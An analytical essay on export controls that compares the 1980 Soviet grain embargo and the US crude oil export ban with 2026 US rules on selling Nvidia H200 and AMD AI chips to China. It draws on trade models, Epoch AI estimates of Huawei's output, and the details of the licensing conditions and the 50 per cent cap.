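The Soviet Union replaced about half of the lost grain within nine months. Argentina refused to cooperate with the embargo. Australia, Canada and the European Community promised to limit their sales to "traditional" levels, which in practice meant at least as much as in any earlier year. The Soviet Union paid premium prices and ran down its stocks, and its meat production fell by 3 per cent. Shipping was also a bottleneck, because Argentina's harbours were so shallow that the same cargo needed about twice as many ships. The CIA expected Soviet imports to recover to 34 million tonnes the following year even if the embargo continued. President Reagan lifted it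 in April 1981.

American farmers lost less than the 17 million tonnes suggests. Grain that could not go to the Soviet Union went elsewhere, and total American exports of corn, soybeans and wheat hardly changed during the embargo (Zulauf, Coppess and colleagues, 2018, *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*). The government also spent about $2.2 billion to make up for disrupted sales, according to Agri-Pulse. But the American share of the Soviet market dropped at once and was still below its old level years later (Zeimetz, 1987, *Effects On The Ussr Of The 1980 U.S. Embargo On Agricultural Exports*).

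Economists disagree about the embargoes' longer-run effects. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) attributed the 1980s farm crisis to recession, high interest rates and the dollar, and found that the embargoes of the 1970s had little lasting effect. Zulauf and colleagues doubt this, because American corn and wheat exports had barely exceeded their early-1980s peaks almost 40 years later. They also note that the Soviet embargo was the fourth American interruption of farm exports in seven years, so buyers may have been reacting to the whole series.

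The ban on crude oil exports lasted much longer. Congress imposed it in 1975, after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States, and it had little effect while American output was falling. Then shale drilling raised production from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to 9.4 million in 2015. Much of the new oil was too light for American refineries built to process heavier crude, and the ban let producers sell very little of it abroad. At one point in 2011, American crude was about $31 a barrel cheaper than foreign crude.

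Congress lifted the ban on crude oil exports in December 2015. Exports rose from 465,000 barrels a day that year to almost 3 million in 2019, according to GAO's *Crude Oil Markets* (2020). In the months after the repeal, the prices producers received rose by 4 to 9 per cent relative to world prices in four of the five largest oil states. Refiners paid for part of that gain. The gap between petrol and crude prices, a rough measure of their margins, shrank by 9 to 17 per cent in 2016 in four of those states. Refiners could not pass the cost on because the world market largely sets the price of petrol. New pipelines also raised crude prices in some regions, so the repeal does not account for the whole change.

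American crude exports reached a record 5.6 million barrels a day in April 2026, when disruption in the Strait of Hormuz sent foreign buyers to the United States (Troderman, 2026, *U.S. exports of crude oil and petroleum products reached record in April*). High fuel prices also revived interest in export bans. President Trump backed a ban on diesel exports that September (Walker, 2026, *Trump backs ban on diesel exports*) but dropped the idea ten days later (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump nixes risky midterm plan in surprise turnaround*). Russia banned most diesel exports in July 2026, after attacks on its refineries, then allowed some shipments in October under an agreement with Trump. It planned to raise these shipments from 510,000 tonnes in October to about 2.15 million in November (Business Standard, *Russia to extend diesel export curbs with exemptions for global markets*).

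### What makes a good strategic

Governments call many goods strategic without defining the word. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a test that they apply to goods from oil to AI:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the good's economic or military value. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so buyers and sellers tend to ignore it. Nationalisation is how much of that cost or benefit goes to one country and not to its rivals. Because the three factors are multiplied together, a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Armies need machine guns, for example, but these are not strategic because most countries can easily make or buy them.

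Ding and Dafoe identify three ways such externalities arise. The cumulative logic applies in industries, such as aircraft engines, where newcomers struggle to match the experience and scale of established producers. The infrastructure logic covers technologies, such as railways, that raise productivity across a whole economy. The dependency logic applies when a country needs something that has few suppliers and few substitutes, such as rare earths from China. Wheat is important but scores zero for externality in their scheme, while oil and chips show all three logics.

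The scheme fits the grain embargo well. The Soviet Union had been expected to buy 72 per cent of its imported grain from the United States, but it quickly found other sellers. Soybeans in 1973 came closer to being strategic for Japan, because one country grew most of the world's crop. Ding and Dafoe accept that a good's score can change with markets and technology.

Oil is the scheme's model of a strategic asset, yet American producers gained when Congress lifted restrictions on oil exports. A high score means that a good deserves a government's attention, but it doesn't settle whether to keep the good at home. The scheme's logics can also conflict. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, so withholding it gave the United States leverage over China. But the lost sales could strengthen European and Japanese competitors by giving them revenue and experience.

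Officials also have to apply the test to particular products. In 1986 the United States negotiated limits on imports of machine tools in general, although Japan dominated only some specialised types. "Chips" is just as broad a category, covering cheap washing-machine controllers as well as the H200.

### Properties that change the case for relaxing

The number of suppliers matters most in the short run. Several countries export grain on a large scale, so an exporter that refuses a sale often loses it to a competitor. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, so withholding them denies a rival more than withholding wheat would. This weakens the case for selling chips to that rival, though that case grows stronger as other suppliers catch up.

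Switching suppliers takes longer with chips than with bulk commodities. A miller can replace American wheat with Argentine wheat after small adjustments. Oil is less uniform, and some refineries are built for heavy crude. An AI developer that changes chips may have to rewrite and test a lot of software. A ban therefore hurts customers more at first, but once they have done that work, they have less reason to come back. An exporter that expects to relax its controls eventually has a reason to do it before its customers switch.

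Unlike grain and oil, chips are not used up when people use them. A country that stops buying chips keeps the computing power it already has, while one that stops buying oil soon runs short. This is the strongest reason for caution about selling chips to a rival, because the seller cannot undo a sale by refusing the next order. Ding and Dafoe draw a related distinction between goods that a country must keep buying and weapons that it need not buy continually, but their formula does not include durability. Chips fall between these two categories, since a buyer can keep running old ones but needs new ones to keep up.

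Chips become obsolete quickly, so selling an older model gives away less of an advantage each year. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a new Nvidia chip is about 1.6 times as fast as one from a year earlier and about seven times as fast as one from four years earlier. But an unsold chip also loses value quickly, while oil left in the ground can be sold later. A chip company with unsold stock therefore has more reason than an oil producer to press for controls to be relaxed quickly.

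Chip companies learn from production and use revenue from one generation to design the next. A ban can take sales from the exporter and give a competitor the orders it needs to improve. This supports relaxing controls if the exporter's sales would displace the competitor's. Learning matters in farming too. Brazilian and Japanese researchers worked out how to treat the Cerrado's soil, and Brazil kept that knowledge after the embargo ended.

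Armies need food and fuel, but the military value of an extra tonne of wheat is small and easy to predict. An AI chip has a wider range of military uses, which are harder to predict, and the same chip can also run a hospital's software. Military use is a good reason not to sell chips to a rival, but a weak reason not to sell them to an ally that will guard them.

Grain is very hard to trace once traders have mixed it in a silo or a ship. The CIA could only assume that about 500,000 tonnes of American grain had reached the Soviet Union through other countries, and the European Community would not share data on cargoes passing through its ports. A chip can carry a serial number, and many sit in data centres that inspectors can visit. This makes it more practical to sell chips to named buyers with conditions attached. But one AI chip can cost as much as a hundred tonnes of wheat, so smugglers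 need to move far less cargo.

A developer can rent a chip that stays in a data centre abroad, whereas wheat has to be delivered before anyone can eat it. A government can therefore allow rental but refuse shipment, since the data centre's owner can cut off the customer later. But a ban on shipments alone still allows rental, and the United States moved to close this gap with its rule of November 2026.

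### A one-year ban on wheat and on chips

Suppose an exporter stops selling to one country for a year and then resumes. In this example, other sellers replace half of the lost wheat, as in the Soviet case, and chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year. The other figures are invented.

Suppose a country uses 10 million tonnes of wheat a year, buys 4 million of them from one exporter, and has 1 million in storage. The exporter then bans sales to it for a year. Other sellers supply 2 million tonnes at higher prices and the country empties its stores, so it uses 9 million tonnes, 10 per cent less than usual. The exporter sells its wheat elsewhere, perhaps at a slightly lower price, partly to customers whose usual suppliers are now serving the banned country. When sales resume, the country can use 10 million tonnes a year again. Its stores are empty, it has some new suppliers, and none of the wheat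 it bought during the ban is left.

The same country owns 100,000 AI chips, each providing one unit of computing power, and had planned to buy 50,000 new ones at 1.6 units each, which would have added 80,000 units for a total of 180,000. If other suppliers can replace only a tenth of the planned addition, or 8,000 units, the country ends the year with 108,000 units. That is 40 per cent less than planned but more than it started with. Its developers probably pay more for the chips they can buy or rent. The exporter loses little if its factories are already full and other customers want the chips, but otherwise it loses a great deal.

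Suppose the country then buys 50,000 next-generation chips, each providing about 2.6 units. They add 130,000 units, bringing the country's total to 238,000 instead of the 310,000 it would have had without the ban. It is still 72,000 units short, but that is now 23 per cent of the planned total. The shortage fades as newer chips arrive, though more slowly than a shortage of wheat, unless the country can place an extra-large order to catch up.

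The difference matters more when a government relaxes a standing ban for one year and then restores it. A wheat buyer soon uses up what it bought, but a chip buyer keeps 80,000 extra units of computing power for as long as the chips work. After the ban returns, the exporter can withhold only newer chips, spare parts and technical support.

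## Judging whether the exporter gains: competitive position and rival supply

An exporter with a long technical lead can sell a rival its older chips and keep the newest for itself and its allies. But a long lead also makes those older chips more valuable to the rival, which cannot make anything as good.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, the Chinese company Huawei's flagship AI chip in 2026, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which has the same processor as the H200. Nvidia's newer B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. If the United States sells the H200, it keeps a large lead but supplies a chip about twice as fast as the Ascend 950.

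Competition among American companies matters less here because it doesn't give China a supplier outside the controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead, though not enough to cause a major shift in the market. Both are American, and the January 2026 relaxation covers AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

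### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that a company has to pay the full cost of designing a chip however few it sells, and that foreign customers help cover that cost and fund research on the next generation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, argued in 2023 that without global markets its members would lose the scale that finances research and new factories. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that they exported $61.1 billion of chips in 2022.

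ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) modelled the revenue, research spending and jobs that American chip companies would lose in four scenarios, ranging from losing a quarter of their sales to China to losing all of them. The share of sales lost is an assumption of the model, so the results do not show how many sales a given control would prevent.

Developers write programs for the chips they have, and most have Nvidia's, which they program using its CUDA software. AI companies that push these chips to their limits find bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in its software and considers when designing its next chip. If those companies switch to a competitor's chips, the competitor gets this feedback instead.

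A ban gives local chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's products. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent, unified and ambitious. On this view, the exporter keeps its lead longer if it continues to sell to China.

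### The case against selling

Opponents of relaxing the controls point to China's shortage of computing power. If Chinese factories can already sell every AI chip they make, imported chips mostly add to China's supply. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could use the chips to catch up with the leading American models and build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

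Opponents also doubt that sales would slow the Chinese chip industry, because China's government wants a domestic industry regardless. It issued its industrial plan "Made in China 2025" in May 2015, as Ding and Dafoe note, more than seven years before the first AI chip controls. Before 2018, American companies could sell China a wide range of chip products and services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, this trade earned them revenue but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities. So sales did not prevent a Chinese industry from emerging, although it might have grown faster under a ban.

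If opponents of relaxing the controls are right, the exporter earns some revenue, but its rival gets both the imported chips and its own chip industry.

### Economic models of the choice

James Brander and Barbara Spencer (1985), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, studied industries with so few companies that each earns more than a competitive profit. In their model, two companies from different countries sell the same product in a third country. Each decides how much to sell, taking the other's quantity as given. If one government commits in advance to an export subsidy, its company sells more and the other cuts back. The subsidized company's profit rises by more than its government spends on the subsidy.

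Suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units sold. Without a subsidy, each company sells 4 units and earns 16. If the first company's country subsidizes it by 3 per unit, it sells 6 units and the second company sells 3. The first country earns 18 after paying for the subsidy, while the second company's profit falls to 9.

An export ban does the opposite. If the first government forbids its company to sell, the second company sells 6 units and earns 36. The exporter loses its profit of 16, its competitor gains 20, and the buyers still get 6 of the 8 units they bought before. This is a simplified version of the supporters' argument.

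If the competitor can make only 1 unit, the exporter sells 5.5 units without a ban and earns about 30. With a ban, the buyers get 1 unit instead of 6.5, and the competitor's profit rises from 5.5 to 11. The ban costs the exporter nearly twice as much as in the previous case, but it denies the buyers far more units and helps the competitor less. The effects of a ban therefore depend heavily on whether Huawei can expand production.

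Brander and Spencer's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if the companies compete by setting prices, the best policy is usually an export tax. Brander and Spencer's model also leaves out military risk. In it, the buyers are in a neutral country, whereas most buyers of Huawei's chips are in China.

*Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (Paul Samuelson, 2004) models how a rich country is affected when its trading partner becomes more productive. The two countries make two goods with labour alone, in competitive markets. The rich country gains from lower prices if the partner gets better at making the good it already exports, but can become permanently poorer if the partner gets better at making the rich country's export.

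In an invented example, Country A has 100 workers, each of whom can make 1 chip or 1 roll of cloth a day. Country B has 200 workers, each of whom can make a quarter of a chip or 1 roll of cloth a day. Everyone spends half their income on each good. With trade, A makes only chips and B makes only cloth, a chip costs 2 rolls, and A consumes 50 chips and 100 rolls a day. Then B's workers learn to make a whole chip a day. The two countries now have the same relative costs and no reason to trade, so A consumes 50 chips and only 50 rolls a day, even though its own workers are as productive as before.

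Samuelson attributed the rich country's loss to its partner's progress, not to trade itself, so he did not conclude that the rich country should close its borders. For a chip exporter, the practical question is whether selling speeds up or slows that progress. Imported chips may help Chinese companies catch up in AI models, while a ban may help them catch up in chipmaking.

In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Maxim Alekseev and Xinyue Lin model trade policy when war is possible. Goods in their model serve both civilian and military production, often through long supply chains, and governments care about relative military strength as well as consumption. The case for restricting a good depends on how heavily the military relies on it compared with civilian users. A chip used widely by civilians could therefore deserve milder controls than a rare component used mainly in missiles.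 To apply this to AI chips, officials would need to know how much of China's AI computing serves its armed forces, which is hard to find out.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models a dominant country that can threaten to cut off supplies that other countries find hard to replace. Those countries can protect themselves in advance by giving up some of the gains from trade. In the model, the dominant country's power rises steeply as its share of supply approaches 100 per cent, so a modest alternative source removes much of that power. When many countries protect themselves separately, world trade breaks up more than any of them would want.

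In the model, one reason to sell chips is that customers who depend on them can be pressured later. But that pressure works only while the customer has no good alternative, and every threat gives the customer a reason to build one. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this work and points out that a restriction can also benefit the dominant country even if it destroys some value for its own companies. It cites another model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise the restricting country's welfare.

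### How much local production exports displace

The two sides disagree mostly about one number, the displacement rate. This is the amount of local computing power that the buyer's own chipmakers fail to produce for each unit it imports. In the first year,

net added computing power = exports − displaced local output = exports × (1 − displacement rate)

In this invented example, a country makes 900,000 H100-equivalents of computing power a year and imports one million H200s. One H100-equivalent is the theoretical speed of one Nvidia H100, and an H200 counts as one because it has the same theoretical speed. The example also assumes that for every unit of output local chipmakers lose in the first year, they lose one more over the next three years because they have less revenue and experience.

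| H100-equivalents | 10% displacement | 60% displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Local output displaced in the first year | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Net added in the first year | 900,000 | 400,000 |
| Further local output lost in years 2 to 4 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Net effect over four years | +800,000 | −200,000 |

At the higher rate, the buyer has less computing power after four years than it would have had without the sale. The break-even rate in this example is 50 per cent. Even above that rate, the buyer gets computing power sooner, which may be worth more than a larger amount later if AI is advancing quickly.

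### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the upper extreme of the estimates.

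Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's AI chip output, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Three million H200s would provide nearly three times as much computing power.

The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 contain stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 contain HBM made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory instead. The stockpile should run out in 2026, although Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

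A company in this position can sell all it makes whether or not Nvidia is allowed to compete, so the displacement rate in 2026 is probably much closer to 10 per cent than to 60. This supports the case against sales, at least for now.

A sale that is unwise in 2026 might make sense in 2030, because Huawei could be producing many more chips by then. If it relies on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch expects it to produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would still be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but enough that imports would take many orders from Huawei. By then, three million H200s would also increase China's supply by a much smaller proportion.

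H100-equivalents do not account for memory or software. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output of chips made with Chinese HBM would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's output, three times its share by processing speed. Huawei's worse software reduces its effective share, because developers get less out of each chip.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Capacity grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, at a total cost of $6.4 billion, and Epoch projects 141,000 in early 2028. Three million H200s would match the capacity of 37 data centres of its August 2026 size.

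### Software and lost customers

Huawei's software, CANN, dates from 2018 and is still much harder to use than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI predicts in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, if they can get them.

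Chinese developers are switching to domestic chips where they have to. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Developers short of computing power have a strong reason to fix Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks their feedback could start the cycle of improvement that helped Nvidia, but that the cycle has barely begun. Huawei is making the switch easier by supporting CUDA's style of programming on the Ascend 950, releasing much of its CANN software for outsiders to modify, and connecting its chips to widely used tools such as PyTorch.

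The software argument is therefore the best reason to think that a ban does lasting harm to the exporter, since customers who have rewritten their code may not come back. But allowing sales would only partly prevent that harm. Chinese companies know that Washington can stop the supply again, so a sensible one would buy H200s and also keep its software working on Huawei's chips. It would have less reason to keep that alternative if the relaxation were permanent.

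### What controls have cost American companies

The most careful estimate of the cost comes from a study by Crosignani and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They compared American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its lists of restricted parties against similar companies that exported to other Chinese customers.

The study examined share prices around 250 such announcements between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers. Within 20 days, a supplier's shares had fallen by an average of 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain. That is a one-off loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in all.

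Company accounts are consistent with this. In the three years after a customer's listing, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, but investment did not fall significantly. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods. They did not find enough new customers at home or in friendly countries to make up for the lost business.

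For most of this analysis, the researchers left out 17 suppliers whose share prices were hurt more by a later listing of a customer than by the first. This could make the losses look larger, although they report similar but less precise results with all suppliers included.

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher reaches a more optimistic conclusion about research. Schumacher studied the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares in September 2024, and used their statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. Affected companies spent 68 per cent more on research in the two years after the controls of October 2022 than in the two years before, compared with an increase of 27 per cent at unaffected companies. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, both groups had raised their research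 spending by about 30 per cent.

These figures do not show that controls are good for research. The 2022 controls covered AI chips and the equipment to make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher offers this explanation himself, along with government subsidies, close ties to leading customers outside China, and market shares large enough to absorb a loss. He also chose companies that were in the index in 2024, which excludes any that had done badly enough to drop out.

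The two studies are compatible because a company can lose its Chinese customers and still increase its research budget if its other customers are buying much more. The New York Fed study covers many industries and ends before most of the AI boom, so its averages probably overstate what controls now cost a chip company with more orders than it can fill.

A company that can already sell every chip it makes gains little revenue from a Chinese order, because the chips would have gone to another buyer. The Institute for Progress has proposed a method for checking whether H200 exports would take chips from American customers, which the January 2026 rule forbids. If officials apply the rule strictly, the exports they allow will add to total sales and help pay for research, but they will allow few during a shortage. The argument for exporting to raise revenue would become much stronger if demand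 for AI chips outside China fell.

### The foreign-availability test

American law has long recognised that a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out a formal test for this, with four conditions:

1. The buyer's country can actually obtain the item, either by making it or by importing it.
2. The item comes from a source outside the United States.
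3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
4. It is of comparable quality, judged by such features as function, performance, technological approach and service life.

An exporter can ask for an assessment at any time, or within 90 days of being refused a licence. It must supply evidence, such as foreign catalogues or production figures, and the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide once the assessment begins. If all four conditions are met, the Secretary removes the national security control or approves the licence. The president can overrule the Secretary on security grounds but must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to end the availability.

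For China and other "controlled countries", supply is enough if it meets the country's military needs, a much lower bar than meeting all of its demand. Huawei's output falls far short of what Chinese AI companies want, but it might already cover what the armed forces need. Quality would be harder to show. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. That is well above the 4,800 threshold in the American rules but only half the H200's figure.

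The test has little practical force over AI chips. It applies only to items that BIS controls under the legal category of "national security", and since October 2022 BIS has controlled AI chips under a different category, "regional stability". The test also rests on the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress replaced in 2018. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Bulgaria and Romania, which joined NATO in 2004.

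U.S. law now limits unilateral export controls less strictly than it once did. According to the National Academies, the 1979 Act, as amended in 1988, allowed unilateral national security controls only on items that were unavailable from foreign sources. The 2018 Act's *Statement of policy*, in the U.S. Code, states only that unilateral controls are generally less effective when items are widely available abroad, and that the government should limit them to protecting specific American interests. The Act also requires the government to keep evaluating how its controls affect American competitiveness.

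### A lead held jointly

The U.S. Code also describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind, and chipmaking equipment shows why. American companies make many of the machines a chip factory needs, but only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron compete with American ones in equipment for several other stages of chipmaking.

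When the United States restricted exports alone, some of the business went to companies in allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers of the listed Chinese companies, especially those in allied countries, earned more revenue after the American restrictions. One of their examples is ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

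The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but the company could still sell the previous generation there. Japan introduced licensing for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands introduced it for some of ASML's less advanced machines that September and for more of them a year later.

Because these controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, the country's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. The United States could not have created it by restricting only its own companies.

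Gaps remain where the partners' rules differ. Huawei plans to make up for its larger transistors by stacking layers of circuits, in its smartphone chips from 2026 and in its AI chips from 2030. Epoch finds that controls on the machines that etch the vertical channels connecting these layers cover the American supplier Lam Research but not Tokyo Electron. No export controls cover the machines that bond the layers, which come mainly from Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

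CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* explains that allies hold back on export controls because their companies have different commercial interests and their governments do not always see China as the United States does. The allies also have not applied their controls to goods made abroad, as the United States does, so their companies may be able to sell to China through foreign subsidiaries.

An American control on a machine that Tokyo Electron sells freely to China reduces Lam Research's orders but denies China little, so relaxing it would carry little risk. Persuading Japan to match the control instead would protect more of the lead over China. Relaxing a control that the partners share is more dangerous because they are likely to relax theirs too, as they did within a year when the United States raised its export limit for computers in 2002. Selling H200 chips to China also makes it harder for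 Washington to ask Dutch and Japanese companies to give up their own sales.

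## Setting the limit for a rival: AI chips for China

The United States has relaxed its AI chip controls for China twice, for Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and for the much faster H200 in 2026. Both times it issued licences slowly, and the Chinese government discouraged or restricted purchases of the chip.

### The H20

The H20 fell below the 2023 thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one. That summer the government agreed to allow sales again, and Nvidia promised it 15 per cent of the revenue. The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* then reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at BIS, which had lost staff through buyouts and resignations, and that the bureau had not yet issued any H20 licences. It also reported Beijing's warnings about the chip.

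The H20 also showed that a limit on TPP alone can leave much of a chip's performance unrestricted. It has only 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so it runs trained models better than one would expect from its TPP.

### Where the 2026 limit falls

The table compares four chips with the January 2026 limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, using manufacturers' specifications and dense speeds. For example, AMD's MI325X does about 2,615 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 20,919. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's.

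| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

The MI325X falls below the limit on total processing performance (TPP) by less than half a per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) apparently started from the two chips whose sale Trump had agreed to and set the limits at round numbers just above their specifications. It names both chips in the rule but does not explain why it set the TPP limit at 21,000 rather than 16,000 or 30,000. It published no analysis comparable to the one Goodman and colleagues wrote for the computer limits in 1995.

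The limit excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had asked to sell them to China as well, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By November 2026, the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin family.

The limits have no timetable for increases, so they become stricter relative to the best chips each year unless BIS amends them. That is a safer default than raising the limits repeatedly, as happened with computers in the 1990s. But it also gives chip companies a reason to lobby for a higher limit every year or two.

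### The conditions

For a chip below both limits to get case-by-case review, the exporter must also certify facts about supply, the buyer and the shipment. Without those certifications, BIS applies the old presumption of denial.

The relaxation covers only chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent duty, before sending them to China. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from any other country, for transfers within China, and for sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad. All the legal trade therefore passes through American customs, where officials can count the chips. After delivery, a Chinese company needs American permission to resell its chips to another company in China, but BIS has few ways to find out about such sales.

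An exporter selling AI chips to China may not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, including models it does not sell there. The rule is meant to stop Chinese buyers from worsening a shortage in the United States. It allows for "normal lead times", which BIS does not define. If every customer has been waiting a year, an exporter could argue that a year is normal. Most of the evidence of compliance also comes from the exporter, although BIS promises to check it routinely.

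**No diversion of factory capacity.** Even if the exporter has plenty of H200s, making more of them could use production lines that would otherwise make newer chips for American customers. The exporter must certify that this will not happen. This is hard for officials to check because they would need to know what TSMC would have made without the Chinese orders. The condition also covers only the factories that make processors. High-bandwidth memory comes from other factories and is scarce too, so using it in chips for China leaves less for American buyers. BIS could catch that problem only through the condition on delayed orders.

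**Screening of buyers and users.** The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, weapons programmes or organisations on the Entity List, and none of these may use them remotely. The exporter describes the buyer's customer checks and physical security to BIS, and names any remote users based or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. These steps are meant to stop a civilian company from serving as a front for the armed forces. However, they depend on what the buyer tells the exporter, and Chinese authorities could order a company to give them access despite its promises.

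Under the screening rules, a buyer that rents out computing power must not give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. But BIS would struggle to prove which chips a company had used to train a particular model.

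**Laboratory tests.** The laboratory that tests each shipment must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It chooses the sample itself, must have its headquarters in the United States, and may have no financial stake in the sale apart from its fee. The tests should catch an exporter that sends a faster chip under an old name, but they don't show who will use it. BIS said in its press release that the tests verify "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to check only technical capabilities, such as processing speed and memory.

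### How the 50 per cent cap works

BIS also limits how many chips an exporter can send. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may be no more than half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count of American shipments starts at the product's launch and ends on the day of the application. Because both totals are for the same chip, its TPP cancels out, and the cap becomes

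maximum exports to China = 0.5 × units shipped to American users since launch

In a hypothetical example, American users have received 1.2 million H200s. Their total TPP is 1.2 million × 15,832, or about 19 billion. China may receive half of that, 9.5 billion, which equals 600,000 chips. If the exporter has already sent 150,000, it can send another 450,000.

The cap prevents an exporter from designing a chip for China alone, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a product with no American sales has a cap of zero. The cap also keeps China's stock of each eligible chip smaller than America's.

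The cap does much less to limit exports in any one year. Suppose American customers move to newer chips and buy only 50,000 more H200s the following year. The cap rises to 625,000, and the exporter can send the remaining 475,000 to China that year, nine and a half times as many as Americans bought. The exporter can sell more units of a chip to China at once if the chip is older and more popular in the United States.

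It is also not entirely clear which exports BIS counts towards the cap. The law firm Covington (2026) describes the cap as applying to the chips exported under a licence, which would let an exporter with several licences send half the American total under each one. The introduction to the rule refers to "aggregate shipments" to China and Macau, which suggests a single cap for all licences together. The cap would be effective only on this second reading. Even then, each product has its own cap, so the total allowed rises if more companies or models qualify.

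The cap also doesn't apply to chips too weak to need a licence. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. A card that needs no licence must have a TPP below 4,800. Three million cards at that ceiling would have as much processing power as about 910,000 H200s. The real figure is lower, and graphics cards usually lack the fast links that help with training large models, but the orders show how a buyer can offset a limit on each chip by buying more of them.

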